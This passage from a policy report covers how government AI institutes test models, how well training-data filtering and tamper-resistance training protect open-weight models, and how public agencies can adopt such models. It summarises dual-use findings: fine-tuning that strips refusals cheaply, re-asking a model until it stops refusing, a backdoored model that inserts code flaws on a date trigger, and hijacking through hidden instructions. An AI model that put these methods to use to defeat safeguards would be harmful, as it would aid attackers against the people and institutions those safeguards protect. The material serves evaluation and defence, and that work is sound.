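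Some of these private findings depend on public work, though. The blog post that Khanna cites for the escape is about Kimi K3 breaking out of UK AISI's benchmark evaluations, so the researchers were apparently using tests funded by British taxpayers. Whittlestone and Clark give an older example. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades showed that commercial face-analysis systems, including those of IBM and Microsoft, worked better for some genders and skin types than others. IBM improved its system in response. The project had built on a dataset and methods from NIST, which then tested more than a hundred systems in 2019 and found similar problems across the industry. The outside project reported the problem first, but it might not have happened without NIST's earlier work.

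Governments also increasingly work with companies on this research. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from the company's partnership with CAISI. Such arrangements make sense when a company has skills that an agency lacks. The agency still needs enough expertise to tell a good test from a bad one, especially if the company also sells services to the developers whose models it tests.

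Critics can also point out that findings often come too late or go unused. CAISI's first tests of DeepSeek and Japan's tests of GLM-5.2 were both published months after the models were released. But people keep adopting models for years, and a warning about hijacking is still useful to an agency that has not yet chosen one. At least some of CAISI's findings have a definite user, because it has an agreement to support AI testing at the point of purchase with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. Whittlestone and Clark recommended starting every project with a small pilot for an official who needs the answer.

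The danger of political interference is harder to answer, because CAISI's recent history is the main evidence for it. Its stated purpose changes with the government. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the Safety Institute would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre. According to NIST, its current duties include representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping the United States dominate international standards. Those duties give CAISI a reason to be gentler with American models than with Chinese ones, even if its scientists are scrupulous.

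Congress could reduce the problem by giving the director a fixed term and setting legal deadlines for publication. There may be some support for this in both parties. Khanna is a Democrat, and Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Budd argued that open findings help the whole field of AI testing and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. It also helps to have institutes in several countries, because one government can't hide or distort a result nearly as easily when UK AISI and Japan's institute can download the same weights and repeat the test. Closed models don't allow this check, because each institute needs the developer's cooperation.

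Published research can also help attackers. The missing blinks are a small example, since forgers could learn what to fix from a description of the flaw. The administration seems to have had a similar worry about hacking, because the Wall Street Journal linked the pause to fears that people would misuse models such as Mythos. There are good reasons to keep a working attack or a recipe for disabling safeguards secret, but the case for hiding an open-weight model's test scores is much weaker. A capable attacker can download the model and run similar tests, while the hospital or town council that might become the target usually cannot, so secrecy mostly keeps defenders uninformed. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 strike a sensible balance by giving scores and methods for attacks on flaws that developers have already fixed.

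### How to tell whether funding brings earlier warning

None of these cases proves that public funding causes earlier warning, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Better records would help. For each serious risk, an institute could note four dates: when its staff first measured the risk, when they told someone who could act, when anyone else reported it, and when it first did harm. The lead time is then:

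lead time = (date of the first outside report or first harm, whichever came earlier) − (date when the institute told someone who could act)

For GLM-5.3, the lead time is minus 34 days if CAISI told nobody before it published, because Z.ai's warning came first. It could be higher if CAISI briefed other agencies earlier. For the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, the lead time is positive, but its length is unknown because OpenAI fixed them before anyone else reported them. Even a positive lead time is of little use if it is shorter than the time needed to respond. Two weeks is plenty of time for a company to change a filter, but a health service needs far longer to replace old software.

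Some findings have to stay secret for a while. An institute can still prove when it made them by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once the institute releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. The institute should do the same for every warning, including those that turn out to be false alarms. Otherwise it could register dozens of warnings and take credit for the few that came true.

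An agency could test whether its funding makes a difference, which dates alone would not show, by awarding some grants and computing time by lottery. There are usually more good applicants than places, so it could draw from proposals that reviewers rated about equally. It could then count how many risks the winners and the losers reported over the next few years, and how early. If the winners reported no more than the losers, the money probably paid for work that would have happened anyway. Serious discoveries are rare, so a single round of 50 grants would show little, and several countries would have to pool their results.

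Institutes can also make predictions that others can check. UK AISI's eight-month doubling time can serve as one. Later tests on the same kinds of task would show whether governments relying on it should plan for less time.

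## Safeguards that stay in place after release

Users can remove most of the protections on an open-weight model, so researchers are looking for safeguards that are built into the weights and difficult to undo. The best ones so far make an attacker's job harder, especially in biology, but none would stop a skilled attacker who has the right data.

### Why ordinary safeguards fail

A self-hosted model keeps its trained-in refusals but doesn't come with filters, monitoring or account bans. Refusal training mostly teaches a model when to withhold information, and the information stays in the model. Further training can therefore reverse the refusals without adding new information.

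*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open-weight models still refuse harmful requests after tampering. It covered 21 models with up to eight billion weights, including five with special defences, and scored their answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). Tampered models counted only if they kept at least 90 percent of their score on a general test, because a model that has lost most of its abilities poses little threat. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmful help. In a smaller trial, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were just as easy to alter.

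Users can also lose safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning models even on harmless data made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own documents should therefore retest whether it refuses such requests.

Sometimes people can get past a model's safeguards without altering the model. Safeguards barely hindered UK AISI's hacking tests in July 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

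### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can filter training data to remove text on a dangerous subject before training begins, so that the model never learns knowledge that someone could later extract. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with staff from UK AISI and the research group EleutherAI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. A word list flagged documents that contained at least two suspect terms. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version dropped everything flagged, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

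The researchers measured the effect of filtering with public multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, while guessing would score 25 percent. After they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, the filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered one. When the models could not compare the choices, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on other subjects.

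O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing biology. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the biology knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts how a finished model processes dangerous subjects.

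Filtering fails when somebody supplies the missing information in the prompt. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions from biology paper abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. Someone with a search tool could make up for some of the missing knowledge this way, although they could also read the papers without a model. Circuit breaking helped by stopping models from using the abstracts. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

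When the study came out, Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that a filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That now looks too optimistic. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the study's fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing. The data may be a bigger obstacle. The harmless documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used came from a project that cost over $200,000. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable data and would also need expert help.

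Data is much easier to get for protein models, which learn from the sequences of proteins instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. As a precaution, the developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viruses out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights to test how well this works. Removing viral proteins from the largest model's training data made its predictions about viral mutations noticeably worse and barely changed its other predictions. They then restored the lost performance by fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public. This took at most $79 of computing for the largest model and about $15 for one with 650 million weights.

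The paper suggests that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but the trend is uncertain because each model was trained only once. In its summary, UK AISI calls filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

### Stronger ways to filter

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make filtering more thorough by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical knowledge as a stand-in. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one 30th of the computing.

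Those factors measure how far filtering holds a model back, but not how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to undo it. Undoing the word-by-word method took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a standard "unlearning" method applied after training, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much. The word-by-word method also made refusals easier to teach. After the same refusal training, the filtered model turned down medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, so developers can combine filtering with refusal training.

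*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) supplemented filtering by adjusting the weights at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with a billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about as long as 15 to 20 novels. On medical exam questions, the method's advantage over word-by-word filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

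These numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens a model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer difficult questions. The models also differed in size and in how much text they were trained on. An agency can compare methods within each study, but it shouldn't rank methods across studies by their token counts.

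A filter may also achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without the same cut in biology data. The two did about equally well on biology. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore weak evidence that the filter worked until somebody tests the model.

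### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer that already has a finished model would need to start again. Several groups have instead tried to make finished models harder to alter. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method in which the developer simulates attacks during extra training and adjusts the weights to make the attacks less effective. The paper reported that TAR was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks in the paper's own tests.

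TAR did less well when others tested it. Hossain and colleagues found that it lowered a Llama model's worst score for harmful answers from 0.88 to 0.76, but also cut its accuracy on a general test from about 45 percent to 18 percent. Few people would choose a model with that loss of accuracy over an unprotected one. About eight points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

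According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, researchers who invent defences against hostile training often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. One reason is that an attacker can vary many settings, and a defence that holds under one combination may fail under another. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations for each pairing of model and attack.

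Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none reliably withstood the full range of attacks. The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and mostly harmless data. One called Booster, after some tuning, cut the harmful-answer score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. This could be useful against accidental damage, but a determined attacker would train for longer. These results concern refusals, so they are not evidence against data filtering, which the study did not test.

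### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that cannot prevent tampering can still find out what tampering would achieve, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions behind the test, which were whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the company's "High" danger level (absolute risk) and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology (marginal risk).

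Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability. Then they trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking. They compared the resulting models with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below the "High" level, and with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

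In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the other three. The only test where no existing open model came close to it was on troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and gpt-oss was clearly ahead on that test even before the extra training. The nonprofit SecureBio helped run four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with web access.

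Extra training helped much less with hacking. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain could have been due to chance, and the model still scored below o3. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the five simulated network attacks. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

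OpenAI did not give the other open models the same hostile training, so its comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But the company also used fairly simple tools and did not restore the filtered-out biology documents to the training data, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

The hacking result no longer describes open models in general, because Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack in 2026 without any hostile training. The method is still useful, though Wallace and colleagues share the concern that small marginal risks can add up over successive releases.

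Few developers publish anything similar. *Open Technical Problems* examined the documents for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, one from each developer. The documents for six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, sometimes in a single sentence. Only the gpt-oss documents reported tests of an altered model, and none mentioned training to resist tampering. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

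### The list of open problems

UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes current methods and the gaps in them. The institute's staff also helped write *Open Technical Problems*, which sets out 16 unsolved problems in five groups.

| Stage | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Which dangers filtering works for; how to filter many languages, images and very large datasets; whether models can work out dangerous skills from harmless text |
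| Training | How to remove knowledge so that it stays removed; how to plant false beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it looks up |
| Testing altered models | How to set common standards; which alterations show the worst case; which attacks are worth testing; how to check thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | How to keep part of a model secret while users run the rest; how to make that arrangement fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
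| Tracing models | How to make hidden marks survive changes; how to work out which model another came from; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

Progress is uneven. *TamperBench* gives researchers a common way to test refusals, and *DETER* supports the list's suggestion that defences might last longer if developers applied them during the main training. Planting false beliefs looks less promising. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology documents to the training data and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The fake documents often improved the filtered models' test scores, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the subject.

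Encryption is further from practical use. It could let people run a model while the developer controls what they feed into it, but existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Proof of training would be especially useful to governments because a developer could use cryptography to show that it had left certain material out of its training data without publishing the rest. At present the calculations require far too much computing power for a large model, so agencies have to rely on the developer's word and their own tests.

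### Biology and hacking

Filtering works best when a danger depends on specific facts that appear in a small part of the training data, as it does in much of biology. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models became good at predicting the proteins of a particular family of viruses only if they were trained on data from that family. They therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive biological data as well as to the models. Such controls would address a weakness of filtering by making it harder for attackers to get the missing data, which they need to restore the ability.

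Even in biology, filtering removes some useful knowledge along with the dangerous, because the two overlap. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, removing medicine raised the measure of error by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on other subjects, so it also made the model somewhat worse at biology. A research hospital might reasonably prefer an unfiltered model on its own secure computers.

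Hacking is harder to filter out, because fixing a flaw requires understanding how someone could exploit it, and both jobs draw on ordinary programming skill. A developer could remove collections of attack code, but removing programming altogether would ruin the model for most customers. *Open Technical Problems* leaves open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence. The gpt-oss results suggest that this would be difficult, because the model's failures at hacking came mostly from general weaknesses that developers are trying to fix anyway.

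Filtering is also a poor way to change a model's general behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge but not for broad tendencies, such as being abusive or agreeing to harmful requests. Those tendencies don't depend on rare facts, and in some experiments, models that had seen more toxic text were easier to train not to produce it.

An agency judging a downloadable model should count its refusals as almost no protection against a determined attacker. Filtering the training data deserves more credit in biology, if someone has tested a fine-tuned copy and tried giving the model the missing information. The agency should also ask who could undo the filter. Fifty dollars of computing is no obstacle to a university laboratory, but having to find the data and run the training could stop a beginner until someone skilled publishes an altered copy.

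Moonshot says it cut hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An agency could test this safeguard by comparing the model's hacking ability with that of other models that are equally good at programming, first as released and then after the same amount of fine-tuning on hacking tasks. If Kimi K3.1 Pro started lower but quickly caught up, the filtering would have given defenders very little extra time.

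## Adopting an open-weight model in a public agency

A tax office or hospital that wants to use an open-weight model has to check whether the model does a particular job well enough, at an acceptable cost, and on terms its lawyers and security staff can approve. A better model will probably appear within months, so the agency also needs a procedure it can repeat quickly.

### Defining the task

The agency should first describe the job specifically enough to test. A housing office, for example, could ask for a five-line summary of each incoming letter, with a warning on any letter that mentions eviction. "Use AI to improve correspondence" would be too vague. The office should also write down how many letters arrive each month, which languages they are in, what personal data they contain, who will check the summaries and how many missed eviction warnings it could tolerate.

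A narrow task limits the harm a wrong answer can do and may suit a small model that runs on a single chip. A general assistant lets staff discover uses that managers hadn't thought of, but nobody can test it for all of them. The task also determines which official requirements matter most. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo on political neutrality, gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truthfulness will probably matter more than neutrality. The agency has not finished defining the task if two experienced employees can't agree on what a good answer looks like.

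### Choosing where the model runs

A closed service is the quickest way to get the most capable models, and the agency needs no chips and few specialists. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much US federal purchasing, made a 27-month agreement with OpenAI for discounted, usage-based access to ChatGPT (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). But the agency then depends on the supplier's timetable. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring one version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Politics can also disrupt a service. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the federal government's "very public breakup with Anthropic" in early 2026. An agency has relied too heavily on one supplier if it has no tested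 replacement when a retirement notice arrives.

If a contractor runs the open-weight model on its own computers, the agency still pays only for what it uses, and it can move the same model to another host if the first raises its prices. But the agency has to send its documents to the contractor, which may compress the model or add filters without telling anyone. The agency would notice this as an unexplained drop in its test scores under the same model name.

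Self-hosting is best for records that must not leave the agency, or for work that needs the same model version for years. The agency needs staff who can keep the server running and install security updates. Signs that an agency should not have chosen self-hosting include idle chips, overdue updates and employees who paste documents into a public chatbot because the official one is too slow. An agency can also combine the three options, for example by self-hosting a small model for medical records and buying a closed service for programmers.

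### What self-hosting costs

Hosting companies usually charge by the token (a word or part of one), and a million tokens is about 750,000 English words. An agency that hosts the model itself pays for its chips by the hour instead.

Suppose it rents eight chips at $3 an hour each. A month has about 730 hours, so the bill is 8 × $3 × 730, or $17,520. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have enough memory to hold GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight. If two engineers look after the system and each costs $180,000 a year with overheads, they add $30,000 a month, which is more than the chips. The break-even point is the amount of use at which self-hosting costs the same as a paid service:

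break-even (millions of tokens a month) = monthly cost of chips and staff ÷ price per million tokens

| Price of the paid service | Break-even, chips only | Break-even, chips and two engineers |
|---|---|---|
| $3 per million tokens (round figure) | 5.8 billion tokens | 15.8 billion tokens |
| $4.40 per million output tokens (GLM-5.2) | 4.0 billion tokens | 10.8 billion tokens |
| $50 per million output tokens (Claude Fable 5) | 350 million tokens | 950 million tokens |

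The chip rent and salaries are assumptions that an agency should replace with its own quotes. An employee who asks 40 questions a day and gets 500-token answers uses about 440,000 output tokens in a month of 22 working days, so it would take nearly 25,000 such employees to reach 10.8 billion tokens. Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and hosts charge for those too. With ten times as many tokens per answer, about 2,500 employees would be enough. Charges for input tokens, which the table leaves out, lower that number further for an agency that summarises long documents. If the alternative is Claude Fable 5, self-hosting GLM-5.2 breaks even at about 2,200 employees with short answers, provided GLM-5.2 can do the job.

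Idle time makes the threshold harder to reach. Office hours cover only about 176 of the month's 730 hours. To produce 10.8 billion tokens in that time, the eight chips would have to generate about 17,000 tokens a second throughout, which is probably too fast for such a large model. The agency could switch off rented chips at night, save long jobs for the evening or share the server with other agencies.

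Sharing a server helps because it is much more efficient when it answers many people at once. The model card for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* gives a speed of 49 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip handling a single request at a time. At $3 an hour, that comes to $17 per million tokens if the chip is always in use, or about $70 if it stays on all month but people use it only in office hours. If the chip could handle 50 requests at once, each at half the speed, the cost at full use would fall to 68 cents per million tokens. Few small agencies have that many simultaneous users, so for them privacy and stability are better reasons to self-host than cost.

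### Checking the licence and origin

The MIT licence, which DeepSeek and Z.ai use, places few restrictions on an agency. But an agency that hires a large company to host Kimi K3 should ask to see the host's separate agreement with Moonshot, because a host without one might have to withdraw the model before the contract ends.

A model's name may not reveal where it came from. AI Singapore published Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5 under the MIT licence, but built it on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to imitate a larger Qwen model. An agency should record both of these models, since a flaw in either, or a ban on it, may also affect the model the agency uses. American defence contractors must now look into the origins and ownership of the AI they use, according to the law firm Freshfields.

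Under Vought's memo, a federal agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guides for users and a way to report bad answers. For more sensitive uses, the agency can also ask about training done outside the United States and changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. The memo does not require these requests for models acquired under a free, open-source licence, but it tells agencies to make their own checks before use. The exemption is practical because a downloaded model often has no vendor to answer questions. A model whose licence has conditions, such as Moonshot's, may not qualify for the exemption.

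Foreign origin raises four separate concerns, and an agency needs a different precaution for each.

**Data sent abroad.** Anything typed into DeepSeek's own app goes to the company's servers in China. An agency that hosts its own copy of the model avoids this, but it should still block the server's outgoing connections, because other software on the machine could send data out even though the weights can't.

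**Hidden behaviour.** Somebody could train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular trigger. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a trigger that the testers haven't thought of, so the agency also has to limit what the model can access and check any code it writes. A model from any country could have a hidden trigger, and so could an altered copy that a stranger uploads under a familiar name. To avoid altered copies, the agency should download from the developer's own account and check that the files match the published originals.

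**Political slant.** The Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI found in DeepSeek's output would matter a great deal in a public chatbot that answers questions about foreign affairs or history, but very little in a tool that copies dates from forms. Self-hosting the model does not remove the slant, which is in the weights.

**Hijacking.** In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's older models were especially likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, resisted much better, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to this risk. AI Singapore's model card warns that nobody tested its model against hostile prompts. A hijacked model can do little damage if it can only write summaries for a person to read, and much more if it can send email or change records.

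### Which restrictions cover the weights

Some government bans cover only a company's app, so an agency can still run the company's model on its own server. Others cover everything the company has developed, including its models.

| Rule | Who must follow it | App or online service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act for 2026, section 1532 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Covered | Covered |
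| US defence act for 2026, section 6604 | Intelligence agencies, for national security systems | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Homeland Security order, October 2026 | Federal civilian purchasing | Covered | Covered, but unclear for models derived from DeepSeek's |
| Texas ban, January 2025 | Users of state devices | App covered | Not covered |
| Australian direction, February 2025 | Federal government agencies | Covered | Probably covered, since it includes DeepSeek "products" |

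All five apply to DeepSeek, and none names Qwen or Kimi. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer. The Secretary of Defense can allow exceptions for purposes such as research, testing and critical missions. The intelligence agencies' rule, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, covers only the DeepSeek "application or any successor application or service".

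Summaries of these laws can be misleading. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes section 1532 as also prohibiting systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the section only requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance against other companies from those countries. Unless the Secretary has issued such guidance, section 1532 does not stop a Pentagon office from using Qwen. An agency should therefore have a lawyer read the rule itself. It should also keep a list of the base models each of its systems depends on. Without the list, it may not discover that a ban applies to one of its systems until after the deadline for removing the model.

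In March 2026 GSA proposed a much broader restriction, a contract clause that would have required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", with no components made or controlled by foreign entities. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that in a June draft GSA instead asked contractors to maximise their use of American-controlled models. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected that the draft might exclude open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

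The final clause took effect on 19 October. It separates open-weight models from "fully open" ones, which come with their training code and data. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors do not have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to subcontractors for fully open models, but open-weight models get no such exception. This may make little difference to a downloaded model, because a supplier counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If a contractor runs Qwen on its own machines, Alibaba never sees the data and so would probably not count as a subcontractor, but an outside company hosting the model would.

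### Testing on the agency's own documents

Public benchmarks can help an agency shortlist models, but they rarely include documents like its own. The housing office could take 200 old letters, including some unusual ones, and have two experienced employees agree on the right summary and warning for each. It would then run every shortlisted model on the same letters with the same instructions, and record the acceptable answers, serious errors, time and cost. It could also give some of the letters to employees who haven't seen them, to find out whether the model is better or worse than current practice.

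With 200 letters and a success rate of 90 percent, chance alone can move a score by about four percentage points in either direction, so a two-point lead is a weak reason to switch models. The office should also look at the letters on which two models disagree, because missing an eviction matters more than leaving out a date. It should keep the test letters private and include some with hidden instructions, to check whether they can hijack the model. If the test set is too easy, the office will find out after launch, when staff keep rewriting the summaries of a model that had an excellent score.

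USAi, a platform run by GSA, lets U.S. federal employees try different models and compare their strengths and limits before buying anything. It is free to agencies, though GSA did not say in its launch announcement whether the models included open-weight ones. In March 2026 GSA and CAISI agreed to improve the testing on USAi. According to GSA, CAISI will help GSA choose benchmarks and run tests in real federal workflows, and the two plan to write checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that they will develop tools to measure a model's performance after an agency starts using it.

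NIST began a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, an organisation that provides data learns how leading models perform on its own task without running the tests itself. NIST keeps the data private and publishes the results. This would suit a small agency, but the programme is accepting very few outside tasks in its first phase. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so an office that handles letters will probably have to wait.

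Until then, such an office could use the draft four-stage method in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) to build tests around its own goals. The agency would still have to supply the documents and the people who know the right answers.

### Approving the platform once

Before a government system goes into use, a senior official usually must formally accept its security risks. In the United States, this approval is called an authorisation to operate. If an agency seeks approval for a complete system built around one named model, it may have to repeat the whole process for each new model. Notable models are released every few weeks, so the agency would always be using an old one.

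A faster approach is to approve the platform once and treat the model as a part that the agency can replace. The approval covers the servers, user accounts, network connections and records of use. It also sets limits on any model that runs there, such as which documents it may read, which tools it may use and whether it can reach the internet. A new model that stays within those limits needs only a short check:

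1. Confirm the licence, the base model and any restrictions on its origin.
2. Download the weights from the developer in a format that cannot run code, and check that the files are intact.
3. Run the fixed set of documents and the hijacking tests.
4. Let a few employees use the new model alongside the old one.
5. Record who approved the change, and keep the old model ready in case the new one fails.

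A well-prepared team could probably do all this within a month. If the new model needs more access, for example to send email or run programs, the agency should go back to the security official. Otherwise a series of small changes could turn a summarising tool into a powerful agent that nobody has properly approved.

A short check may miss differences between models, including hidden behaviour, which is a good reason to keep doing a full review each time for systems that make decisions about people or control equipment. For a tool that drafts text for an employee to check, the limits on the platform provide most of the protection, and a long review of the weights would probably add little.

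Congress has pushed the Pentagon to be both faster and more cautious. Section 1521 of the 2026 defence act sets mandatory timelines for officials who approve cloud-hosted platforms, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 1533 requires a framework for assessing all the department's major AI systems, including testing procedures and security requirements, Lawfare reports.

### Writing contracts that allow replacement

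A contract that names one model can keep an agency from switching to a newer one, just as a slow approval process can. The agency should instead specify the job and the minimum score on its own tests, and let the contractor propose a new model that meets those requirements.

The main federal policies are two budget office memos of 3 April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, which replaced those of the previous administration (Department of Energy, 2026). Vought's memo of December 2025 added the neutrality requirements and will expire after two years unless the budget office extends it. GSA's new clause is more detailed. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, so contracting officers could use it immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking. They may also add it to existing contracts.

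Zava recommends that private buyers copy the clause's terms on replacing a model. Before a contractor withdraws a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency may run its own automated tests on the system in the form its employees use. If the contractor finds that a change has made the model less accurate or weakened its safeguards, it must tell the agency within seven days.

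These terms have gaps. The contractor promises only "reasonable efforts," and the seven days start only when it identifies the problem. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to provide a successor. An agency with its own copy of the weights can keep the old model running for as long as the comparison takes. According to Will, the government may also suspend use of a model at any time, which is useful in an emergency but requires a fallback.

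When a contract ends, the rules require the contractor to permanently delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights, unless the agency tells it otherwise in writing. An agency that has paid for fine-tuning should therefore secure its own copy of the weights before then, in case the next contractor needs them.

### Starting, monitoring and replacing

The housing office should start with a small group of employees who check every summary against the letter. Once errors are acceptably rare, it can widen access and check a random sample each week. Employees also need an easy way to report bad answers, which Vought's memo requires of federal agencies. If nobody reports any, employees may have stopped reading the letters.

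Rerunning the fixed tests each month helps to find the cause of a problem. If a self-hosted model's score falls, somebody has probably changed the instructions, the settings or the surrounding software. With a hosted model, the host may also have changed something. If the score holds steady but complaints increase, the incoming letters may have changed, and the office should add recent ones to its tests.

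Agents need closer monitoring because they act as well as write text. GSA's clause requires contractors to provide a summary of the steps, sources and human access that the system records. Zava quotes the clause's warning that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The records can show that an agent opened the wrong file but may not show why.

An agency should switch models when a candidate does clearly better on the agency's own documents, costs much less for the same quality, or fixes a serious weakness, or when a new restriction bars the current model. It can skip other releases. Employees have learned where the current model tends to go wrong, and after each switch they have to learn this again for the new one.

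### Singapore's SEA-LION

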